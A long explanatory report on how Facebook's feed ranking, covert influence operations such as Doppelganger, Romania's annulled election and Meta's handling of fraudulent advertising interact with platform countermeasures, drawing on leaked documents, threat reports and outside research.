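By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew a disproportionate number of them, though it is unclear from the documents where it used this or what effect it had. In July staff proposed giving several reactions the weight of a like or no weight at all, but the worldwide version was blocked at the last minute. According to a later internal post, the "voice of caution" had won, and Facebook would not distinguish between different emotions. Staff raised the idea again later that year, but the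 weights did not change.

According to Merrill and Oremus, Facebook finally changed the decision because research showed that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. While choosing between a weight of 0 and one of 0.5, staff also asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable". After the weight went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall. The published accounts do not include the size of these effects. At about the same time, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people had used such comments to push posts up the feed.

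Anger may never have been a large part of the ranking. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion times for "love" and 63 billion for the ordinary like. The Cato Institute objected to the Post's headline because "love" had the same weight and people used it at least 25 times as often. At five points each, a week's angry reactions would have come to about 2.1 billion points and a week's "love" reactions to 55 billion. The objection is fair for the average post, but angry reactions clustered on particular kinds of post, where they could count for much more.

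Even so, removing them would leave most of the incentive in place. In the example above, the new reaction weights lower the immigration article's score from 570 points to 420 and the photograph's from 280 to 220, if nothing else changes. The article still scores almost twice as high as the photograph because of its comments. A year after the change, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, which did well with emotional posts, told the Post that the party had not noticed much difference.

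### Predicted sharing further down the chain

The other main repair concerned reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking that raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on it or reshare it as it passed from user to user. A user might therefore see a post partly because of the predicted reactions of strangers who would receive it later.

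Early tests showed that weakening this signal for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, then gave Zuckerberg a proposal to extend it. In an April 2020 memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Stepanov reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think Facebook "could go broad", and would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Staff therefore had to show that the repair would not materially reduce MSI, the measure whose side effects they wanted to limit.

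Restricting the repair to political and health posts also meant relying on classifiers to find them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, acknowledges that the classifier for political posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three groups, together making up 3% of users, would each get a different treatment:

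- Facebook would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares.
- It would demote posts that had already passed through two or more reshares.
- It would remove predicted downstream sharing from the ranking of every post, whatever its subject.

Another 1% of users would serve as a comparison group. None of the treatments required software to decide whether a post was harmful, which made them useful in languages where Facebook had few fact-checkers and weak classifiers. Staff reported that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

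In 2021 Facebook went much further than it had in 2020 and stopped raising the score of political posts for predicted comments or shares. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, drawing on a later Wall Street Journal investigation, notes that staff considered this "defensible" because it neither censored opinions nor relied on imprecise classifiers. The change also lowered usage and hurt the company more than the 2020 repair had. It lasted only in part, as Social Media Today reports that Facebook then gradually put political content back.

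Such losses in engagement can fade with time, as they did when YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Facebook kept a randomly chosen group of users on a feed without some of its quality signals, chiefly those against clickbait and pages that exist to show advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else after a month, but were less active than everyone else after two years. Nobody knows whether the loss from removing predicted sharing would also have faded, because clickbait annoys people in a way that a political argument may not.

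### Repairs that failed or never launched

Some repairs failed for mundane technical reasons. Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so a post could stay at the top of a feed even after its score was halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. Demotion was least effective on the posts with the highest predicted engagement, which the ranking spread most. High weights on live video, up to 600 times that of a like, had also helped low-quality videos go viral. Facebook capped that weight at 60 as part of its emergency measures after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

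In other cases managers worried about accusations of political bias. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an update that would have favoured news sources that users rated as trustworthy. According to an internal post from August 2019, Facebook decided not to reduce low-quality news because it wanted to avoid charges of "perceived anti-conservative bias". A year later, the company's news team wanted to stop recommending pages that pushed highly partisan content, but public relations and policy staff appear to have rejected the proposal for similar reasons. Facebook had said that it never withheld a News Feed change because of the likely effect on one party, and it declined to explain the discrepancy. According to an internal memo, public-policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes.

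Facebook tried to improve the ranking objective itself in one repair. In 2019 it began ranking posts partly by survey answers about whether similar posts had been worth people's time, according to its *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021).

Facebook's incentives also favoured repair over prevention. New America's *Meta's Missteps*, which draws on the leaked documents, reports that several employees complained that the company prioritised problems it could quantify. Staff could get credit more easily for fixing a bug than for preventing one, because the improvement from a fix appeared in the metrics.

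### The troll-farm pages

In October 2019 Jeff Allen, a senior data scientist at Facebook, finished a report on troll farms, organised groups that post provocative material, often propaganda, across social networks. These included the operators in Kosovo and Macedonia who reposted other people's successful content to American identity groups. According to an excerpt reproduced in Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021), Allen counted about 15,000 pages that were run from the two countries and had mostly American audiences, and treated them as a single page to compare their reach with that of other pages.

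Together the pages reached 140 million Americans a month. MIT Technology Review's *Troll farms reached 140 million Americans a month on Facebook* reports that 75% of these people had never followed any of the pages. They saw the posts because Facebook's software recommended them. Allen argued that the company, not its users, had given the troll farms their audience. Only someone with access to Facebook's internal data could have shown this, because the company does not publish how many people see a post.

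The figure counts everyone the pages reached in a month, however briefly, and does not measure how many were persuaded. Allen described the operators' purposes as "largely unknown" and warned of possible ties to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had targeted the same groups of Americans in 2016. Neither Facebook nor BuzzFeed News found concrete evidence of a connection. The 2018 change cannot have created the problem, because troll farms from this region were already active during the 2016 election. Allen's report does establish that after three years of pursuing individual operators, Facebook had still not closed their main route to an audience.

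Facebook replied in 2021 that it had since set up teams, written policies and taken aggressive action against such networks. MIT Technology Review found that five of the pages in Allen's report were still active shortly before it published its article that year. According to the former employee who supplied the report, Allen had left Facebook the same month as the report, partly because he was frustrated that the company's leaders had "effectively ignored" the research.

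### Facebook's reply and outside tests

In October 2021, before Haugen's first television interview, a Facebook executive sent staff a memo titled *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. Its main argument was that political polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media existed, and that it had fallen in several other countries where many people use Facebook. The executive also pointed out that divisive material circulates on messaging apps that have no ranking, but conceded that the 2018 change, by favouring friends and family, made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views.

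The history is a good reason to reject the idea that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. In *Academic Researchers Need Access to the Facebook Papers* (2021), New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics similarly warned against studying Facebook in isolation, since cable television also spread false claims of election fraud to large audiences. But Facebook's own researchers had made the narrower claim that the new ranking rewarded outrage and that publishers and parties were responding, which could be true even if polarisation had been rising for a century.

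Outside researchers have tried to test the narrower claim with public data. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of posts by local Republican and Democratic parties between January 2016 and August 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with the Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled relative to Democratic ones, even though the Democrats posted more often.

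The comparison with Twitter helps because a general surge in Republican enthusiasm should have appeared on both platforms. However, the rise came months after Facebook announced the ranking change, and Facebook made other adjustments in between. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not tell what had caused the rise without access to the algorithm. Meta called the ranking change an "implausible" explanation, partly because it had reduced the amount of public content in people's feeds. But the public content that remained could still have come disproportionately from the posts that provoked the most comments and shares.

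### Gaps in the record

Haugen disclosed more than 1,300 documents, a small part of what a company of Facebook's size produces, and nobody outside the company can check how representative they are. Staff who worked on harms naturally wrote about them. Cameron and colleagues published many of the documents with the help of independent experts, who removed personal details and anything that might help people evade detection. For this reason, they withheld two parts of a series of notes explaining MSI. In *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call the result "unfiltered, if fragmented".

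Reporters who have seen the documents sometimes describe them differently. Metz reports that an RSVP to an event was worth 15 points under the 2018 formula, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30. Accounts also differ in emphasis. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* retold the Post's story about anger as a story about engineers who had to choose a weight for a new signal. Both versions fit the facts up to 2019, but they fit less well with the decision to keep the weight after the company's own data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation.

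Data that a company shares voluntarily can have large gaps. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left about half of its American users out of a dataset it gave to academics studying elections, according to CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021).

Litigation can force a company to produce documents it would not choose to share, but it is slow, and what it uncovers depends on what the lawyers ask for. The D.C. Attorney General's office (2024) demanded records about vaccine misinformation from Meta in June 2021, went to court that November, and won on appeal in September 2023. It then published redacted versions of about twenty internal studies, which add to the evidence that Meta knew vaccine misinformation was still common in Facebook groups and among certain accounts. But the investigation concerned whether Meta had been open with users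 about its rules and enforcement, not how it weighted comments or reshares, and the studies came out three years after the vaccination campaign they might have informed.

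## Investigations of propaganda: violence, elections and networks that return

Allen's report left open what the troll farms in Kosovo and Macedonia were trying to achieve. In other cases the purpose is clear, because UN investigators, journalists or the platforms have traced propaganda to an army, a government or a company working for one. Even when investigators know who ran an account, they struggle to establish how many people saw its posts, how much of that audience came from the platform's ranking, and whether the posts changed what anyone did.

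### Myanmar, 2012 to 2018

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and hundreds of thousands of people fled to Bangladesh. Hostility toward the Rohingya was much older, and deadly riots had broken out in 2012, when few people in Myanmar had internet access. Cheap mobile phones then brought millions of people online within a few years, mostly through Facebook, and anti-Rohingya propaganda spread there too.

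A year after the UN set up a fact-finding mission in March 2017, the mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. In the remarks quoted in Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018), he was explaining how much social media had added to public "acrimony and dissension", not how many attacks it had caused. Some accounts, such as The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times* (2018), have treated the phrase as the UN's conclusion about the killings.

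The mission was more cautious in its report of 27 August 2018. According to CyberScoop, it called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective". Silicon Republic reported that the mission also wrote that the response had improved in recent months, and that how far posts had led to real-world discrimination and violence still needed to be examined.

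According to The Intercept, Facebook five times dismissed UN complaints about posts calling for the murder of a human rights worker. Facebook was slow to respond partly because it had very few reviewers who could read Burmese, so a complaint had little chance of reaching someone who understood the post. The shortage also left engineers with few labelled examples for training classifiers.

Facebook took its most visible countermeasure on the day of the mission's report, a year after the ethnic cleansing began, when it banned the army's commander-in-chief, the army's television network and dozens of other pages and accounts, which had almost 12 million followers. *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Opinio Juris, 2018) reports that the company admitted it had been "too slow to act" and said it now had better technology for identifying hate speech.

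Facebook had also commissioned and paid for a review by BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights. BSR did the work from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control, according to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). When Facebook published the review that November, the company's Warofka (2018) agreed in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to "foment division and incite offline violence". In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR attributed the danger to "a minority of users" in a country where most people were still learning to navigate online information. News outlets treated the review as a confession, but a critic who had read it called it "anodyne" in Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

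Four years later, Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) put much more of the blame on the ranking. Amnesty concluded that Meta's algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence and hatred, and that this substantially increased the risk of mass violence. It argued that Meta therefore owed the survivors a remedy.

BSR was describing exploitation, and Amnesty was describing a side effect. Both can be right, since an army can write the posts while the ranking spreads them, but it is hard to say how much the army and the ranking each contributed. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" cannot explain the violence of August 2017, because it came five months later, although an angry reaction already counted as five likes in 2017. The banned pages also had millions of followers, who would have seen some of the propaganda in a feed without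 any ranking. Allen had data showing that most of the troll farms' American audience had never followed their pages. Without similar data for Myanmar in 2017, outsiders cannot tell how much of the army's audience came from Facebook's ranking.

Facebook may still have some of the evidence. Facebook (2018) later added a note to its announcement saying it had begun giving data preserved in 2018 to the UN body that collects evidence of international crimes in Myanmar. Those investigators are trying to identify people who committed crimes rather than study the effects of a ranking formula.

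Hate speech persists on Myanmar's social media. *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (Human Rights Myanmar, 2026) reports that monitors who followed Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for a year identified 612 posts containing actionable hate speech. The count includes only posts the monitors found, so it cannot show whether such posts have become rarer since 2017.

### Romania's annulled election

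In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election after campaigning largely on TikTok. The Constitutional Court annulled the result in December, two days before the run-off.

Romanian authorities had sent the European Commission classified documents about massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, which networks of automated accounts had allegedly amplified, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Shortly before the court ruled, Romania's president also declassified several summaries in which intelligence agencies described coordinated accounts that became active just before the vote, and influencers who took money to promote Georgescu without labelling the videos as political advertising. The agencies compared the methods to Russian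 operations in neighbouring countries, but the public summaries contained little evidence of who had run the Romanian campaign.

The court held that the campaign had misled voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage through opaque use of digital technology and undeclared funding. Georgescu had reported no campaign spending. The judges ruled on the fairness of the contest and did not estimate how many votes the videos had changed.

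Later in December the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the funding for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and had its own candidate. In that campaign influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and many commenters named Georgescu. The party acknowledged commissioning a campaign but denied meaning to help him. The size of the campaign for Georgescu is therefore poor evidence of Russian involvement, although a Russian operation remains possible because several groups may have promoted him for different reasons.

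The case also shows a limit of removing fake accounts, because paid influencers are real people with real followers. TikTok's software has no obvious way to tell from viewers' reactions that someone paid for a video. TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed specifically at Romanians during 2024. That figure does not measure the networks' reach or their contribution to Georgescu's result.

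The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the DSA in December 2024, and Romania reran the election in May 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not reached a finding. DailyBusiness.ro reported on 8 October that it was still requesting large amounts of information from TikTok and might also use evidence from other European elections. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and that the aim was not to decide who should have won. In November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommendations, but these concern users who repeatedly see similar harmful material. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had found that a social media platform's recommender system might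 breach the DSA.

### Doppelganger and its returns

Meta has been removing the Russian campaign known as Doppelganger since 2022 and has published more about it than about any other covert influence network. The operators copy the websites of real newspapers, fill the copies with invented articles, and use fake accounts and advertisements to attract readers. Much of the material attacks Western support for Ukraine.

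In August 2022 researchers found the first traces of the operation, six Facebook pages that were buying advertisements about Germany's approaching energy crisis, according to DFRLab's *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022). Meta traced these pages, and others that German journalists had found, to a much larger network. That December it named two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, as the operators. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) uses hacked correspondence to describe a team of hundreds that works under Russia's Presidential Administration.

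The table covers the campaign from that point on. Its later rows draw mainly on The Record's *Russians impersonate Washington Post and Fox News with anti-Ukraine stories*, Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) and *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a study by Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation.

| Date | Countermeasure | What the operators did | Source |
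|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta removes 1,633 accounts, 703 pages, 29 Instagram profiles and one group | Kept trying to return | DFRLab |
| 2023 | The EU imposes sanctions on both companies | Added imitations of the Washington Post and Fox News | The Record |
| 2022 to 2024 | Meta blocks the campaign's websites and publishes a list of more than 6,000 domains | Stopped linking to the sites on Meta's platforms, but kept them running | Meta |
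| November 2024 to February 2025 | Meta's software blocks most new accounts and advertisements | Stopped targeting the US, Ukraine and Poland on Meta's platforms, and posted images without links | Meta |
| January to May 2026 | Meta detects the new Hungarian advertisements before the election | Fell silent for over a month, returned in March to target Hungary, then went back to France and Germany | Meta |
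| October 2026 | X suspends many of the accounts | Used more than 1,000 accounts to promote posts about elections in the US, Israel and France | Alethea |

Blocking the websites kept the copied newspapers that gave the campaign its name off Facebook. By early 2025, its posts there were pictures with a few words on them, often on hijacked pages unrelated to politics. Meta called these posts "memes to nowhere". But the operators could still use the copied newspapers on other platforms. In May 2025 they registered three new domains imitating Israel's Walla! News and the French titles Le Parisien and Le Point. Alethea found that they waited 17 months before using them.

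The campaign has also split into smaller operations. In 2026 Meta removed several that it attributed to the Social Design Agency and to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. One promoted a party in Armenia's June election and addressed Armenians abroad. Another ran polls with leading questions in Moldova, then advertised the answers as neutral statistics.

The operators can easily create new accounts. Every promoting account that Alethea sampled from the October campaign was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October, two days before the first posts. The operators are contractors, and Meta expects them to continue however badly their campaigns perform, because their clients pay them to keep trying. Meta made the same point about fraud, spyware and terrorism in its August 2026 report, writing that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates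 them.

### Whether removals shrank the audience

Takedown reports are good evidence of what a platform found and how the operators responded, but weaker evidence that takedowns work, because platforms choose which cases to publish and mostly count accounts. The three offshoots that Meta described in most detail had 104 Facebook accounts and 78 pages together, far fewer than the 2022 network. The operation may have shrunk, or its operators may have become better at hiding it.

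Outside researchers have sometimes found much larger audiences than Meta's own reports suggest. AI Forensics' *No Embargo in Sight* identified more than 3,800 Facebook pages that had run pro-Russian political advertisements in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024, reaching over 38 million accounts. Parts of this operation belonged to Doppelganger. One of the researchers told CNRS News that Meta had moderated less than 20% of the pages. Meta published three updates on its efforts against Doppelganger during the same period.

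Reach includes users who scroll past an advertisement, so it does not measure influence. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined leaked screenshots from the Social Design Agency with more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already detected. It estimated that the agency's advertisements received over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the sanctions of July 2023 and earned Meta at least $338,000. That is roughly 15 clicks per advertisement, at about $2.75 per click. Some people will have absorbed a slogan without clicking, but few read the invented articles.

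Meta reported in February 2025 that it was blocking the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to advertise, typically before anyone saw them. If so, removals and automatic blocking reduced the campaign's audience on Facebook, not just its number of accounts. Meta is assessing its own work here, and it cannot count the advertisements it fails to recognise. But the operators' behaviour supports its claim, since they dropped their links and stopped targeting several countries on Meta's platforms, while other researchers found no similar retreat elsewhere.

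The October 2026 campaign on X generated many reposts but does not seem to have won a real audience. More than 50 fake accounts posing as Israelis and French voters each posted once. About 1,000 other accounts then pushed those posts into popular conversations on unrelated subjects, producing an estimated 150,000 reposts in three days. By 10 October only about 38,000 were still visible, because X had suspended many of the accounts. Alethea found that the original posts drew little authentic engagement, so a ranking system that treated each repost as a sign of interest would have greatly overestimated interest in them.

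Other networks in Meta's August 2026 report differed widely in how much they spent per follower. One Russian operation invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute, spent about $6,400 on advertisements and had about 200 Facebook page followers, or about $32 per follower. Another, run from France and Spain and probably for Russian clients, spent $21,400 and had 184,200 page followers, or about 12 cents per follower, mostly through pages that looked local to African countries. The operation first built an audience with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then posted political content to that audience.

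Follower counts can mislead too. When Meta removed a network from Ghana in late 2024, the network's Instagram accounts had about 880,000 followers, but the vast majority were outside the country it was trying to influence. Meta suspected the operators had used fake engagement to look more successful than they were.

*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), a study from the Psychological Defence Research Institute at Lund University in Sweden, examines leaked files from the Social Design Agency. Finabel (2025) cites figures from this research showing that the agency distributed about 40,000 pieces of content and 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024, or some 280,000 comments a day. These figures measure output, not how many people read the comments or responded to them. Propagandists also have good reason to exaggerate, since they have to justify their budgets.

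Lyndell found that the agency kept a folder of its achievements for the Presidential Administration, which included articles debunking the agency's stories. A contractor may treat exposure in a famous newspaper as proof that its work was noticed. Researchers who publicise a failing campaign can therefore help it look successful.

Lyndell concludes that the team has had "more failures than successes", but an occasional success can still matter. In late 2023 a Russian newspaper and a fake American news site published an invented story about yachts bought with aid to Ukraine. Lyndell says Doppelganger planted it. Within weeks several Republican members of Congress had repeated it, including JD Vance, then a senator, who asked on a podcast whether Americans should lose benefits so that a Ukrainian minister could buy a bigger yacht. By then, removing the accounts that first spread the story would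 have made little difference, because politicians were telling it to their own audiences.

The operators have also created news offline. In November 2023 Stars of David appeared on buildings in Paris, and photographs of them spread quickly. EU DisinfoLab reports that the French agency for detecting foreign digital interference found more than a thousand automated accounts on X promoting the images. Three years later, journalists found that the network had interviewed hundreds of Western academics, activists and politicians, some of whom did not know whom they were helping. The network repackaged interviews with 14 Canadians, according to DisinfoWatch's *14 Canadians Interviewed for Russia’s Doppelgänger Propaganda Network* (2026). A system that looks for fake people will not detect such videos when the speakers are real and said the words themselves.

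### Propaganda written with AI

Meta identified some use of generative AI in every covert influence network it described in August 2026. Some operators used it only to make profile photographs, while others ran automated systems that produced text, images and video. Meta regarded this near-universal use as a marked change from a year earlier.

AI has made it much easier to create a convincing false identity. The people behind the Burke Institute gave their invented analysts photographs, biographies, research papers and videos in which the same nonexistent person spoke to the camera. A for-hire operation in Israel used AI to target the ranking more directly. Its groups of automated accounts wrote relevant comments under posts by its main accounts, so that the posts appeared to be provoking conversation. Meta removed 1,044 of the operation's Instagram accounts, which had about 248,000 followers.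 The company does not say how many of those followers were real people or how many the comments had attracted.

Better content has not reliably brought a bigger audience. The Burke Institute had some of the most elaborate fake personas in Meta's report and one of the smallest followings. A pro-Ukrainian network run from Bulgaria and Ukraine used language models to write original articles for its news sites, but its Instagram accounts had about 500 followers. Besides producing content, operators have to find readers and keep their accounts open long enough to reach them.

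Meta argues that its defences still work because they look for coordination, technical traces and unusual behaviour, which AI does not hide. Its report covers only networks that it caught in this way or with help from others. A network that used AI to behave like thousands of unconnected people would be less likely to be caught, so the report cannot show how many such networks exist. Meta expects the contest with these networks to depend increasingly on scale and speed, and warns that defenders may not keep their advantage indefinitely.

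AI companies have also become a source of leads. Meta found both the Burke Institute and the Ghanaian network after OpenAI shared information with it. Propagandists who use a commercial model leave records with the company that runs it, even if the finished posts read as if a person wrote them. They could avoid this by running a downloadable model on their own computers.

The audience for propaganda may now include software. Alethea found articles from the October 2026 campaign in Google's search index and warned that chatbots, especially X's Grok, might cite them when people asked about the elections, but it did not measure how often this happened. Meta now filters material from known influence operations out of the data it uses to train its models, which again works only after someone has found the operation.

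### Less to check the platforms against

People outside the platforms have contributed to many of these discoveries. Researchers and German journalists found Doppelganger's first pages, and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC exposed the fake polling institute in Moldova before Meta reported on it. If fewer people are looking, platforms will find fewer networks, and the drop in takedowns could be mistaken for progress.

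Less information is now public. Meta published four threat reports in 2024, three in 2025 and two in the first eleven months of 2026. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta moved to twice-yearly publication to match the timetable of its DSA reports. A half-yearly report can contain as much detail as two quarterly ones, but researchers may have to wait months longer to learn about a tactic already in use on other platforms. In August 2024 Meta also closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading.

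X has disclosed less. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to test how well platforms resist it, found that X released no enforcement updates during the centre's latest experiment. Meta reported removals for Facebook but published nothing equivalent for Instagram. TikTok was the only platform to discuss the findings with the researchers or to publish detailed information about covert influence operations. It also did best in the test, as sellers delivered none of the fake engagement that the centre ordered for TikTok.

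## Fraudulent advertising: detection thresholds, revenue and repeated failures

Doppelganger's advertisements earned Meta a few hundred thousand dollars, which is trivial for the company. Fraudulent advertisements earn it billions, so effective action against them also reduces its revenue. In late 2025 Reuters described internal documents in which Meta's finance, legal, engineering and safety staff had weighed that cost over four years. The articles won a Pulitzer Prize and are available in full in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta replied that the documents give "a selective view" of how it fights fraud.

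### How an auction selects an advertisement

Whenever Facebook or Instagram has space for an advertisement, Meta's software runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. According to Instagram's help pages, the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the estimated probability that the user will do what the advertiser wants, and a quality score that partly reflects how people respond to the advertisement, for instance by hiding it. The highest bidder can therefore lose. Leaving quality aside, a simple version of the score for an advertiser who wants clicks is

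score = bid per click × estimated probability of a click

In the invented example below, a shoe shop competes with a fake investment scheme for the same user.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Estimated probability of a click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop | $2 | 1.5% | 3.0 cents |
| Investment scam, at first | $3 | 0.5% | 1.5 cents |
| Investment scam, after the user clicks on a similar one | $3 | 1.2% | 3.6 cents |

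After one click, the model predicts that the user will be more interested in such offers, so the scam advertisement now wins the auction without a higher bid. Meta's staff knew of this effect and wrote that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them. It is a side effect of personalisation, because the model updates its predictions in the same way whether the click comes from a future victim or a satisfied customer.

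The quality score could in principle correct this, but victims often discover the fraud much later and elsewhere. Nick Sharp of Britain's National Crime Agency says in Campaign Asia's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads* that fraudsters very commonly attract people with an advertisement and then move them off the platform.

Outside researchers have found signs that Meta's software affects who sees deceptive advertisements. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), which studied a panel of users, found that Hispanic participants saw more of these advertisements than others did. The difference appeared only when advertisers had specified almost no target audience, so Meta's delivery software probably caused it. The study also confirmed that older users saw scams and clickbait more often.

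Meta's software can improve scam advertisements. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, submitted test advertisements in which he asked users whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. The software suggested ten AI-generated variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", and offered to spend the budget on whichever performed best. Horwitz declined, but the original advertisements reached more than 20,000 people.

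### The disputed size of the problem

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, including illegal gambling and prohibited medical products. Staff separately estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

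Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it covered many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it. A few months later Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told a London conference that high-risk scams "might" bring in 3% to 4% of revenue, but stressed that this number was not validated. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) converts that to between $5 billion and $7 billion for 2024. Meta's objection is a good reason not to treat the whole $16 billion as fraud, but the company's later estimate is close to the $7 billion in the documents.

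Stone also said that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far in 2025, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta (2026) put removals for the full year at over 159 million and said that 92% of these came before anyone had reported the advertisement, a percentage that leaves out scam advertisements Meta did not remove.

A fall in user reports is better evidence that fraud has fallen, though users may also stop reporting if Meta doesn't act on their reports. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

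### What a 95% threshold leaves in place

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, the company bans an advertiser only if the estimate is at least 95%. The table shows how this rule could affect 100 hypothetical advertisers, assuming the estimates are accurate, so that 80% of those rated at 80% are committing fraud.

| Estimated probability of fraud | Advertisers | Frauds | Honest businesses |
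|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

With the threshold at 95%, Meta bans the 20 advertisers in the top row. One of them is an honest business, and 31 of the 50 frauds remain. With the threshold at 70%, Meta bans the top two rows. Only 7 frauds remain, but Meta also bans 7 honest businesses.

The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let H be the harm from leaving a fraud in place and C the cost of banning an honest business. If a ban is the only remedy, it is worth imposing on an advertiser with fraud probability p when

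p × H > (1 − p) × C

At p = 0.95, the two sides are equal if C is 19 times H. A company that bans only advertisers it is at least 95% sure are frauds therefore treats one wrongful ban as being as bad as leaving 19 frauds in place. At a 70% threshold, the ratio is about 2.3. Users bear most of H, whereas Meta loses revenue when it bans any advertiser, honest or not, so it has an incentive to set a higher threshold than its users would choose.

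In 2024 Meta also began charging suspected fraudsters below the threshold more to win an auction, a measure it called "penalty bids". If the penalty halved the investment scam's score in the earlier example, the scam would have to bid more than $5 per click, instead of more than $2.50, to beat the shoe shop. A fraudster who makes $4 from each click would give up, but one who makes $10 would stay and pay Meta more. Stone said that in tests, scam reports fell and advertising revenue dropped slightly, so the penalty seems to have reduced fraud at some cost to Meta.

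Meta also used the penalty when there was little doubt that the advertising was deceptive. It found that more than half the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. Meta raised the prices it charged the company and kept selling to it, though it told Reuters that it later cut ties.

Other rules kept fraudsters on the platform. Meta had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, and some large ones could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so lowering the detection threshold would not have removed them.

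### A limit on lost revenue

The team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of 2025, according to a February document. "We have specific revenue guardrails," its manager wrote. The limit also included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers, so less accurate detection left less room for removing real fraud. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

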